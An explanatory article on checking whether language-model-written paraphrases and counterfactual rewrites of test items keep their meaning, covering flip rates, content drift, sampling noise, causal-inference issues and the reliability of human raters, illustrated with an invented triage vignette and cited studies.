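# Checking that model-written paraphrases and counterfactuals keep their meaning in AI evaluations

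## What does an evaluation take for granted when a language model rewrites its test items?

Researchers evaluate a language model by giving it a set of test items, usually questions, and scoring the answers. A score on fixed items doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way if the items were worded differently, or whether its answers depend on a person's sex, race or manner of speaking. To find out, evaluators write new versions of the items and compare the answers. They once wrote these versions by hand, with lists of words to swap, or with fill-in-the-blank templates. Many now use a second language model to write them.

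A paraphrase is a rewrite of a test item that should change the wording but not the meaning. A counterfactual rewrite should change one chosen property of the item, the target attribute, and nothing else. An evaluator who interprets a changed answer as fragility or prejudice assumes that the rewriting model made the requested change and no other. If the rewrite also dropped a fact, the tested model may have had a good reason to answer differently, and the evaluator would be attributing the rewriting model's error to the tested model.

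### A vignette and three rewrites

Take an invented case of the kind that medical evaluations use, a short patient description (a vignette) with a triage question, which asks how urgently the patient needs care:

> A 58-year-old man has had a dull ache in his upper abdomen since this morning. He feels sick and has been sweating heavily. He takes tablets for high blood pressure. Should he go to an emergency department today?

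A heart attack can show itself as upper abdominal pain with nausea and sweating, so "yes" is the safe answer. Here is a paraphrase:

> A 58-year-old man has had a dull pain in his upper belly since this morning. He feels nauseous and has been sweating a lot. He takes pills for high blood pressure. Should he go to an emergency department today?

A gender-swapped version leaves the sentences alone and changes the patient:

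> A 58-year-old woman has had a dull ache in her upper abdomen since this morning. She feels sick and has been sweating heavily. She takes tablets for high blood pressure. Should she go to an emergency department today?

And here is a paraphrase that went wrong:

> A 58-year-old man has felt nauseous since this morning, with a dull pain in his upper belly. He takes pills for high blood pressure. Should he go to an emergency department today?

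The rewrite reads smoothly but no longer mentions the sweating, so a tested model that now answers "no" has responded to a milder case. An off-target change is any change that a rewrite should not have made. Content drift is an off-target change that alters the information, the question or the request, as this one does.

A change in meaning is easy to miss when the paraphrase is good English. On a conference poster for their paper *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues give the sentence "We couldn't start the board meeting on time" and a paraphrase in which the commencement of the meeting "proved unattainable", which means that the meeting never started, not that it started late.

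### Invariance tests and counterfactual tests

In an invariance test, the evaluator changes an item in a way that should not affect the right answer, then checks whether the tested model answers as before. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, took the idea from software engineering, where programmers check that related inputs give suitably related outputs. The test takes little work because the evaluator only compares the model's answers with each other and needs no answer key. But without a key, there is no reference answer that could reveal a faulty rewrite.

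*PSF-Med* (2026) reports cases in which MedGemma 4B, a medical model that answers questions about chest X-rays, changed its answer when a question was reworded. The model answered yes when asked whether an image showed a pneumothorax, but no when asked whether there was evidence of "a collapsed lung" in the same image. In another pair, replacing "atelectasis" with "lung collapse" changed the answer from no to yes. Pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air) are different conditions, but everyday English uses nearly the same phrase for both. The paper counts these pairs as equivalent in meaning, though a radiologist might not. How strictly an evaluation defines "same meaning" determines which changed answers count against the model.

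A counterfactual test changes the target attribute and treats any difference in the answers as an effect of that change. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of clinical triage recommendations, uses a model to swap pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male" and nouns such as "wife", and tells it to keep all other medical content exactly as written. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) uses Llama 3.1 405B to swap "he" and "she" in medical questions, and cites earlier evidence that language models do this reliably.

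Such a test also assumes that the right answer is the same before and after the swap. That is true for the 58-year-old, but if the patient were 28, changing the man to a woman would add pregnancy to the possible causes of abdominal pain, so a different answer could be correct. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, left 22 of its 9,368 vignettes unpaired because they concerned pregnancy, the prostate and other matters tied to one sex.

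### Counting flips

The usual summary of either test is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the tested model answers the original and the rewrite differently. Suppose a model answers ten invented vignettes about men, and then the same ten rewritten about women:

| Pair | Original (man) | Rewrite (woman) | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | |
| 2 | yes | no | flip |
| 3 | no | no | |
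| 4 | yes | yes | |
| 5 | yes | no | flip |
| 6 | no | yes | flip |
| 7 | yes | yes | |
| 8 | no | no | |
| 9 | yes | no | flip |
| 10 | no | no | |

Flip rate = pairs with different answers ÷ all pairs = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%.

The flip rate doesn't show the direction of the flips. The model sends six of the men and four of the women to hospital, a gap of 20 percentage points, because the flip in pair 6 goes in the opposite direction from the other three. The rate also doesn't capture changes in confidence that don't change the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, give the example of a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Ten pairs are also very few, since one flip more or less changes the rate by ten percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the term "data noise" for the uncertainty that comes from having drawn these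 questions and not another equally good set.

Real audits use far more pairs. Young and Matthews ran 9,346 pairs through five models, which rated each patient's urgency on a five-level scale. They counted any change of level between the two versions in a pair as a flip. Flip rates ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

### Four reasons for a flip

Suppose an auditor rechecks the four flipped pairs in the table. In pair 2, the rewrite left out a symptom, which is content drift. For pair 5, she writes several careful paraphrases that keep the patient male, and the answer changes for those too. This is wording sensitivity, a model's tendency to change its answer when only the wording has changed. For pair 6, she resubmits the original and gets "no" on some runs and "yes" on others, which is sampling noise. Only pair 9 flips repeatedly across different phrasings whenever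 the patient is a woman and never when the patient is a man, so the target attribute, gender, explains that flip. Gender therefore accounts for 10 percentage points of the 40% flip rate.

In real data, several causes can act on one pair, so an auditor usually estimates how much each contributes over the whole set. An invariance test has no target attribute, but the other three causes remain, so an evaluator who reports the flip rate as wording sensitivity is also counting drift and noise.

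Sampling noise is the simplest to measure because it only requires running the same input twice. Language models pick each next word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, at temperature 1, two models grading other models' answers changed their verdicts on identical repeats 13.3% and 13.9% of the time. At temperature 0, which should remove chance, the rates were still 2.8% and 7.9%. The paper attributes the remaining changes to how providers run the models, for instance small rounding differences.

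Noise matters a lot in the triage audit. Young and Matthews submitted 500 vignettes twice to one of their models, Gemini-3-Flash, at temperature 0, and 0.4% of the answers changed. They did not repeat this for the other four models, but they ran all five on a "blind" version of the vignettes without name, age or gender, in which the two vignettes in a pair should be identical. Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, as expected if the gender swap had caused the flips. Nemotron's rose from 43.8% to 63.5%, while those of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral-Small-3.2 hardly changed, at about 12% and 13%. For these three models, most of the flips probably had little to do with gender, although all three had exceeded the 5% threshold that the audit had set in advance to allow for random variation.

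The direction of the flips is more informative here. Random flips should go each way about equally often, but on the original vignettes, DeepSeek's flips underrated the severity of the woman's case 2.15 times as often as the man's. So DeepSeek's flip rate overstated how often gender mattered, but part of it reflected a real bias.

Rewording a prompt tends to change a model's output more than rerunning the same prompt does. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured both effects for a model that labels scientific questions, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. On one of the two labelling tasks, identical reruns at temperature 0 gave kappas of 0.95 and 0.91. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered kappa to 0.68, and replacing the label names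 with neutral codes, while keeping every definition word for word, lowered it to 0.57.

A better rewriting model can reduce content drift, but it cannot remove wording sensitivity from a counterfactual test, because changing a patient's gender in a text requires changing words. Yang and colleagues explain this in terms of causal inference. The evaluator wants to measure the effect of gender but can change it only through particular wording, such as new pronouns or a line reading "patient gender: female". Attributing the result to gender itself requires that every wording would have had the same effect, an assumption statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. The assumption fails for models that are sensitive to wording, so each edit is a compound treatment that combines the attribute with the words used to express it. In their test on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, swapping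 the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of answers, and paraphrasing alone flipped almost as many, 14.1%.

### What the older methods controlled

Word lists and templates would have prevented the lost symptom, because a program that only replaces "he" with "she" leaves the patient's sweating in the text. Evaluators moved away from these methods because the results were often stilted, repetitive, and limited to what the list's compiler had thought of.

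Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, used word-list substitution and a Google language model to remove references to Islam from 200 internet comments. Three of the authors then rated the rewrites without knowing which method had produced each one. They counted a rewrite as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same toxicity label as the original and stayed reasonably close to it in meaning. By that standard, 84.5% of the word-list versions and 62.3% of the model's were good. The standard allowed small additions and deletions, and even a change of topic. When the raters allowed only substitutions of similar or neutral words, the shares fell to 84.0% for the word list and 39.3% for the model.

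The model could make substitutions that a word list could not. For example, it turned "Some people are born transgender" into "Some people are born left-handed", which keeps the comment's argument intact. A list that swaps "transgender" for "cisgender" produces phrases like "cisgender athletes", which still bring transgender people to mind. The two methods performed about equally on three other topics, though each topic had only 20 word-list examples. Models have improved greatly since 2022, so 62.3% is not a reliable estimate of how often a current one succeeds. But a current model still writes the whole text anew and can alter any part of it.

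Fixed templates can also change more than the attribute being tested. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) filled sentence templates with the names of racial groups and asked models to classify the sentiment. Many models misclassified positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all groups. The researchers suspect that this is an artefact of the templates. American writers seldom state that somebody is White, so inserting that word also makes a sentence less natural and less like the text the models were trained on.

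### Two evaluations built on generated paraphrases

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2026) present AUGMENT, a framework meant to restore some of the lost control by requesting specific kinds of paraphrase. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 change only the prepositions, only swap in synonyms, turn active sentences into passive ones, or rewrite the text in a formal style or in African American English. The researchers then test nine models on the resulting questions, which cover social bias and general knowledge. People judged whether 4,452 of the paraphrases followed the instruction, kept the meaning and were realistic, and the researchers tuned automatic filters to agree with those judgements. If no candidate passes the filters, the original sentence stays in the test. This is cautious, but it lowers the measured sensitivity, because a model's answer to an unchanged item can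 flip only by chance.

*PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) applies the invariance idea to embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A language model writes new paraphrases of the benchmark at each evaluation, so developers cannot tune their systems to a fixed set of sentences. Scores fell by an average of 2.72 points on seven English tasks and 1.21 points on the multilingual tasks. To check the paraphrases, Frank and Afli used an LLM judge (a language model used to assess whether a rewrite kept the meaning), which they chose by how well it matched existing human similarity ratings. They also had people rate 400 non-English pairs, which averaged 4.05 out of 5.

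Scores fell furthest in English, and no human rated the English paraphrases directly. Frank and Afli suspect that embedding models have learned shortcuts that work on the familiar English benchmarks. They may be right, but looser paraphrasing would also lower the scores. Model judges gave the English paraphrases an average of 4.22 to 4.68 out of 5 for preserved meaning, depending on the judge, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

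## What must stay the same for a rewrite to preserve meaning?

Researchers have no agreed definition of a paraphrase. In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) counted 25 kinds of rewriting that qualify as paraphrasing, and these differ in how much the meaning may change. One kind adapts a text for readers in another region, for example by changing a pound of rice at about one dollar to half a kilo at about one euro and 50 cents. Gohsen and colleagues require such rewrites only to be similar in meaning. But their stricter group, which requires exactly the same meaning, includes a rewrite that added a clause to a sentence about the lungs, saying where the carbon dioxide came from. An evaluator who asks a model for "a paraphrase" could get any of these kinds of rewriting.

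### Four standards

Each of the first three invented pairs below meets the standard in its own row but fails the one in the next row.

| What must stay the same | Original | Rewrite | What changed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | The pain began this morning. | The pain began last night. | The facts, though he should go to hospital either way |
| The truth conditions | He drove himself home. | He managed to drive himself home. | "Managed" implies that driving was hard for him |
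| The assumptions and implications | He has been vomiting. | He's been puking. | The writer comes across as more casual |
| The impression of the speaker and situation | He has had a dull ache since this morning. | Since this morning he has had a dull ache. | Only the word order |

If a rewrite only has to keep the same correct answer, its meaning can change a lot. A word problem about three bags of four apples can become one about three boxes of four pens. Two requests with different meanings can also have the same right response. A helpful listener might open the window after hearing either "I want some fresh air" or "Could you open the window?" The annotation rules in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) class that pair as a non-paraphrase because a reader needs knowledge from outside the text to connect the two sentences.

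Two texts have the same truth conditions if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Each then follows from the other, which is called bidirectional entailment. Taken strictly, this test rules out many ordinary paraphrases. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives "Do not postpone what you seek to do" and "Do not delay what you seek to accomplish" as a pair with the same meaning, although people can do something without accomplishing it. *Reluctant Paraphrase* treats such losses as a matter of degree. For example, cutting "which was" from "the car which was flashing its headlights" leaves the tense open, which is a very small change. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) mentions bidirectional entailment as one definition of equal meaning but builds on approximate equivalence instead.

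Texts with the same truth conditions can still suggest different things. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie give an example in which some people read how many patients survive after a medical treatment and others read how many die. If 90 of 100 patients survive, 10 die, so the descriptions are logically equivalent, yet people favour the treatment more when they read about survival.

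That preference may be rational. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* presents evidence that speakers tend to describe whatever has increased relative to some reference point, so a doctor who mentions survival may be hinting that survival is better than usual. Under that paper's definition, two descriptions are information equivalent only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Fisher notes in *Meaning and framing* that theorists usually assign such hints to pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond a sentence's literal meaning. A model that changes its answer when survival figures are replaced with death figures may be responding to a real hint, so it would be unfair to count that change as fragility.

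A change of style can keep the facts and hints in a text the same but change how the writer comes across. Gohsen and colleagues' collected examples of exactly equivalent rewriting include a tweet, "Yall kissing before marriage?", and a Shakespearean version, "And you kiss'd before your nuptial?" The question is roughly the same, but a reader would guess very different things about the two writers, and so might a model that adapts its answers to the user.

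### Matching the standard to the evaluation

A rewrite should keep everything the correct answer could reasonably depend on. For a maths item, keeping the same answer may be enough, provided the calculation gets no harder. Names, objects and tone can change.

A triage message must also keep its urgency and certainty. "The pain might be spreading to his arm" and "the pain is spreading to his arm" describe different risks. Rewriting "Should he go to an emergency department today?" as "Should he get this checked?" changes the question. Even "managed to drive himself home" could matter, because a nurse would reasonably take it as a sign of how ill the man was. So the four standards don't always run from weak to strict, because two texts with the same truth conditions can have different correct answers when those answers depend on implications.

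A standard for preserving meaning can also be too strict. Requiring a rewrite to give the same impression of the speaker rules out most changes of vocabulary, and the remaining paraphrases may be too close to the original to test much. It would also forbid the change that a counterfactual test of tone is meant to make. If a rewrite is meant to make a patient sound anxious, the evaluator still has to decide whether "this pain is frightening me" changes only the tone or also reports a worse symptom.

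### One attribute, many wordings

Even when a counterfactual rewrite keeps every other fact, it changes the wording along with the attribute, which makes each edit a compound treatment. Yang and colleagues point out that an edit can be precise, such as replacing one word, while its effect on how the model interprets the whole prompt is unclear. If different wordings of the same attribute change have different effects, the assumption of treatment variation irrelevance fails and "the effect of gender" has no single value.

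Epidemiologists have argued over the same difficulty. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses the case of obesity. Exercise and liposuction both reduce weight but may affect mortality differently, so Hernán and Taubman hold that nobody can say how many deaths obesity causes without naming a specific intervention. The paper argues that this requirement is too strict, because it would prevent researchers from studying obesity, high blood pressure or male gender as causes at all. Bias auditors can similarly report the effect of one particular edit, which is well defined but narrow, or claim an effect of gender, which most readers want to know but which requires more evidence.

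Yang and colleagues list three options from the causal inference literature. Researchers can specify the edit so narrowly that its versions no longer differ in effect, try many wordings and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across wordings. Yang and colleagues use a version of the third option and compare the targeted edit with ordinary paraphrasing.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the effect is often unstable. The researchers ran 14.8 million prompts asking for advice on health, salaries and law through three models. They signalled the user's race or gender with a first name such as Tyrone, an explicit label or a past conversation, and for race also with dialect. For each question, they measured how far the cue shifted the answer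 from the one given without a cue. The type of cue affected these shifts more than the race it signalled. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same type of cue, while the shifts for users of the same race correlated at only about 0.66 across different types of cue.

The choice of cue could even reverse a finding of bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. An audit that used a single cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures measure inconsistency rather than error, because the majority could be wrong.

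The cues also differ in how much they reveal, so wording is only part of the explanation. When Tonneau and colleagues asked LLaMA-3.1 8B to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.4% of the time from an explicit label but at most 11.2% from a name. Names can also suggest social class, and past conversations introduce topics of their own. In one example, a user cued as a Black man had previously asked about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power.

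### What a reader infers from one changed fact

Survey researchers face this problem when they change one detail of a story and compare people's reactions. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) defines "information equivalence" as the condition that changing the detail does not change a respondent's beliefs about the background of the story. Formally, B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent, where Z is the version of the text and B is the respondent's background beliefs. This condition usually fails, because a person who learns one fact infers others that tend to go with it.

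Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not, and all said whether they would support military force against it. They also answered placebo questions about things the label should not affect, such as the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States ten years earlier. In the basic version of the story, the two groups differed on every placebo question. Those who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich country with a white, Christian majority and an alliance with the United States, and any of these beliefs could make people less willing to support an attack.

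Asking respondents to think about the country in the abstract did not help. Adding details about its alliances, trade and military strength narrowed the gaps on those points and on closely related ones, but not on religion, race or oil. The best results came from a story in which chance decided the form of government. An officer shot at the president, and either the president survived and the country stayed a democracy, or the president died and the army took over. In all three versions, people were still less willing to attack a democracy, as in the original finding. A failure of information equivalence leaves a result open to other explanations, but the result may still be right.

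No comparable story exists for race, since it is hard to imagine an accident that assigns a person's race at random. Dafoe and colleagues replicated a study on welfare applicants named Emily or Latoya and added a rating of the applicant as a worker. Respondents then held similar beliefs about Emily and Latoya on most of the background questions, but their answers still differed by name on whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

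Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same problem when a language model plays the respondent. They asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They also asked 991 people similar questions, and the people bought less as the price rose. The simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices, even when the price of zero is excluded.

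To see what else changed with the price, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details that the prompt left blank. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a longer time until the product expired. This is plausible in real shops, where prices go up for a reason, but in an experiment it means that the high-price and low-price shoppers differ in more than the current price.

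Stating the missing details helped only partly. With the competitor's price in the prompt, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often ignore the competitor's price. As the researchers gradually increased the number of personal characteristics from 14 to 30, the error first fell and then rose again. A prompt explaining that the price was drawn at random worked better, reducing the error for every model they tried by between 1% and over 60%. However, that prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers do, so the comparison is itself a compound treatment and doesn't show how much of the gain came from mentioning the random draw.

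Bias auditors could rarely use this remedy anyway, because a triage message with a note that the patient's sex was chosen at random no longer resembles anything a patient would send.

### Attributes that people usually leave unstated

Mentioning an attribute can itself convey information. Linguists call a category marked if speakers usually state it and unmarked if they usually leave it out as the default, as American writers do with whiteness. Comparing "Black president" with "White president" therefore pairs a familiar expression with an unusual one. Comparing "Black president" with "president" avoids the unusual expression, but then only one of the two has a racial label.

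*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026) is a later version of the template study by Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues. They inserted labels for six racial and ethnic groups into three sets of templates. One set described jobs, for instance that a cartoonist of a given race is a person who draws cartoons, so the correct sentiment was always neutral. They trained ten models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. For each group, they calculated the share of positive and neutral sentences that a model labelled negative, then subtracted the average share across groups. They did the same for sentences wrongly labelled positive.

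On the job descriptions, all ten models mislabelled neutral sentences as positive less often when the sentence mentioned a White person. On a more varied set of templates, most models also labelled sentences about White people negative too often. The remaining set showed a similar but weaker pattern. Six models prompted to classify the varied templates without extra training gave similar but noisier results.

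Kohankhaki and colleagues conjecture that markedness is the cause. Testing this properly would probably mean training a new model on text that labels every group consistently, which they did not have the resources to do. They found similar irregularities for the unmarked groups in gender and sexuality, which supports the idea. But several models showed much the same gaps for sentences about African Americans, a group that American texts do mark. The measurement alone can't distinguish an artefact from a gap caused by prejudice.

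One suggested control is to test "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO" to see how much the added label contributes. The control is imperfect because "a CEO" doesn't refer only to White people.

### When the correct answer changes too

Changing some attributes of a text also changes the correct answer. Yang and colleagues compare a targeted edit with ordinary paraphrasing. This comparison can show that a model is especially sensitive to an attribute, but not whether it should be.

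*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) is about classifiers that detect toxic internet comments. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Both sentences are harmless, so the difference is a fault. To measure such faults, Garg and colleagues swap one identity term for another and require the two scores to differ by no more than a small tolerance ε: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, where f(x) and f(x′) are the scores of the original and swapped versions.

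The same requirement would be wrong for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use "gay" as an insult online but not "straight", so a classifier that scored the two comments equally would either miss the insult in the first or wrongly flag the second. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They focused their analysis on comments that people had judged non-toxic, where they expected fewer of these pairs because comments that rely on a stereotype are more often toxic. This is only a rough filter, since it would keep "That's so straight", a harmless comment that becomes an insult when "straight" is replaced with "gay".

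Fryer and colleagues also used only non-toxic comments, because many toxic comments were toxic only because of a slur, and removing it would have changed the correct label. Of their four criteria for a good rewrite, closeness in meaning was the hardest to define, so raters scored it from 0 to 4. A rewrite scored 4 if it removed the attribute and changed nothing else, 3 if it substituted a similar or neutral word, and 2 if it made small additions or deletions or changed the topic. Rewrites that scored 1 or 0 differed too much from the original to be useful.

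The scale had to be this generous because removing an attribute often takes several edits. One original comment argued that headscarves are a cultural choice, not a religious requirement, since some Muslim women don't wear them. The rewriting model replaced the headscarves with yarmulkes and the Muslim woman with a Jewish man. The argument is still coherent, but the rewrite changed the person's sex as well as the religion, and its claim about yarmulkes could be false even if the original claim about headscarves was true.

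The share of rewrites that passed depended heavily on the standard. Of the model's rewrites of comments about Islam, 96.3% deserved the same toxicity label as the original, but only 14.1% met all four criteria with a score of 4 for meaning.

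## How do people check rewrites, and how reliable are their judgements?

Evaluators usually treat human judgement as the final check on a rewrite, and they also use it to tune and test automatic checks. What people notice depends on what the evaluator asks them to do.

### What the raters do

Raters using a scale read the original and the rewrite side by side and pick a number. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test of how much small changes to a prompt lower a model's score, three AI experts rated GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. A scale records degrees of difference, so it reveals generally loose paraphrasing, but it tends to hide a single lost fact. One rater might give a 4 to the triage paraphrase that omits the sweating, because everything else matches, while another gives a 4 to a paraphrase that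 is accurate but clumsy, and the average doesn't distinguish the two problems.

A yes/no question forces raters to decide whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked five raters whether an original and its paraphrase "ask the exact same thing", so that either could replace the other without changing the answer. This helps raters notice a changed request, but in a longer item it can distract them from the facts that come before the question. Both versions of the triage message ask whether the man should go to an emergency department today, so a rater could overlook the sweating and honestly answer yes. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) guards against this by telling raters to reject any paraphrase that adds, removes or changes "key entities, relations, conditions, or the answer-bearing intent", though raters must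 still decide which conditions are key.

Raters can also label each text without seeing the other version. For example, one nurse rates the urgency of the original triage message, another rates the rewrite, and the evaluator compares the ratings. This can expose changes of tone or implication that someone reading the texts side by side would dismiss as style. But it misses any change in meaning that doesn't affect the label. If only one version mentions the man's sweating, the two nurses may well still agree, because he should go to hospital either way.

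When raters label the original and the rewrite separately, their own inconsistency also makes some labels differ. If each nurse independently picks the correct one of two labels 90% of the time, two nurses will disagree on about 18% of identical texts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The evaluator therefore also needs two nurses to label some of the same originals, to measure how often they disagree when the text hasn't changed.

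Raters need to see the whole item, whatever the protocol. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) used paraphrased answer options in multiple-choice tests. One question asked which two terms describe weather, and the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" became "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The meaning is the same, but the new option no longer consists of two terms. Both raters noticed this because they also had to judge whether the paraphrase answered the question.

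### Full validation and spot checks

*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five "human-validated" paraphrases. GPT-4o mini wrote both the questions and the paraphrases. One of the two researchers read all 1,000 paraphrases and corrected or regenerated any that were ambiguous, biased or different in meaning. About 7% needed minor changes. No second person rated the paraphrases, so we don't know how often another reviewer would have agreed.

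The example in the paper suggests a fairly loose standard. The original question asks whether higher education should be free of cost to students. One paraphrase asks whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another asks whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible without financial burden. Students who pay no tuition may still pay for rent and books, and a person can think a policy is fair without supporting it, so a model could reasonably answer yes to one version and no to another.

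Full validation has an advantage over checking a sample, because reviewers can repair every fault they find, while a spot check only estimates how many faults remain. Faghih and colleagues' raters checked about 1,250 pairs from four sets of questions. For GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, they checked 380 of roughly 8,000 pairs. Their judgements matched the automatic filter's on 92.4% of the maths pairs and on 94.6% to 98.0% in the other sets.

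The paper presents these figures as evidence about paraphrases that the filter had accepted. If all the checked pairs had passed the filter, people rejected 29 of the 380 accepted maths paraphrases they checked (7.6%). At that rate, about 600 faulty paraphrases would remain in the full set.

### Which of GPT-4's paraphrases did people accept?

In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation*, Vahtola, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 definitions of 25 kinds of paraphrasing, with one to three examples of each, and had it write 25 sentence pairs of each kind. Four raters, including some of the researchers, judged all the pairs. On average, they accepted 84.7% as paraphrases but found that only 69.6% made the requested kind of change.

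For 21 of the 25 kinds, the raters accepted more than three quarters of the pairs. GPT-4 did best with small local changes, such as swapping synonyms, replacing "happy" with "not sad", or turning an active sentence into a passive one. It did worst when it had to exchange a person for an activity, and produced pairs such as "I love teaching" and "I love teacher". Shortening sentences also caused errors. For example, "The cat chased the mouse and the dog chased the squirrel" became "The cat chased the mouse and the dog did, too", which means that the dog chased the mouse.

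The overall figure of 84.7% is hard to apply to an evaluation. GPT-4 wrote both sentences in each pair, so it could choose an original that suited the change, whereas a model that rewrites test items has to use the items it is given. But some of the 25 kinds of change can easily alter the meaning, such as replacing "finds" with "can find", and an evaluator would not ask for those. The variation between kinds is more useful because it suggests where to look for faults.

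The raters also answered on a four-point scale, and two of them gave scale ratings that did not always match their yes/no answers. One rater did this for about 3% of pairs and the other for about 6%, choosing "paraphrases in some contexts" but answering no when asked whether the sentences were paraphrases. One such pair differed only in whether "the driver" or "the car" accelerated quickly. An evaluator who converts a scale into a pass rate has to decide whether such pairs pass.

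### Do other raters reach the same result?

In the ReproHum project, research groups repeat published human evaluations. Two groups repeated part of a 2021 study by Hosking and Lapata that compared four paraphrasing systems on 200 questions. Raters saw a question with paraphrases from two systems and chose the one that better preserved the question's meaning. Three people judged each comparison. A system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

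*ReproHum #0744-02* (Steen and Markert, 2025) and *ReproHum* (Arvan and Parde, 2025) used the same system outputs as the original study. Both studies recruited raters on Prolific instead of Amazon Mechanical Turk and accepted people from Canada and Australia as well as the United States and Britain. They asked raters only about meaning, whereas the original raters had also judged fluency and difference in wording.

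| System | Original study | Steen and Markert | Arvan and Parde |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | +58 | +57 | +57 |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | +1 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

The ranking was the same all three times, but the scores varied by up to seven points. One of the original claims was that Hosking and Lapata's new system, Separator, preserves meaning better than Latent BoW. Arvan and Parde found a statistically significant difference between the two systems, but Steen and Markert did not.

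Steen and Markert warn that the raters' choices were unusually easy. VAE copied the question in 46% of cases, and DiPS often printed a placeholder instead of a word. They wrote a simple rule that picks exact copies first, then avoids placeholders, and otherwise chooses at random. This rule ranked the systems in the same order as the human raters, except that the middle two were swapped. Current models rarely make such obvious mistakes, so raters may agree less about their paraphrases.

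Even a perfectly repeatable ranking wouldn't show how many paraphrases were faulty. In Arvan and Parde's study, VAE won 78.5% of its comparisons, but this isn't the share of its paraphrases that preserved the meaning. Raters had to choose a winner even if both outputs had lost a fact, and VAE's score would change if it faced different competitors. Such comparisons can help an evaluator choose a rewriting model, but validating the rewrites requires judging whether each one preserved the meaning.

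### Why kappa falls when nearly every rewrite is sound

Researchers usually report how far raters agree, either as a plain percentage or as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out, Cohen's kappa for two raters is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more raters. Suppose two raters judge two invented sets of 100 pairs:

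| | Mostly sound rewrites | Half sound, half faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "same" | 92 | 47 |
| Only rater A says "same" | 3 | 3 |
| Only rater B says "same" | 3 | 3 |
| Both say "different" | 2 | 47 |
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| **Kappa** | **0.37** | **0.88** |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| **AC1** | **0.93** | **0.88** |

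In the first set, each rater says "same" for 95 of the 100 pairs. Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the pairs. The raters agree on 0.94, which is 0.035 above chance out of a possible 0.095, so kappa is 0.37. In the second set, chance agreement is only 0.50, so the same observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.88.

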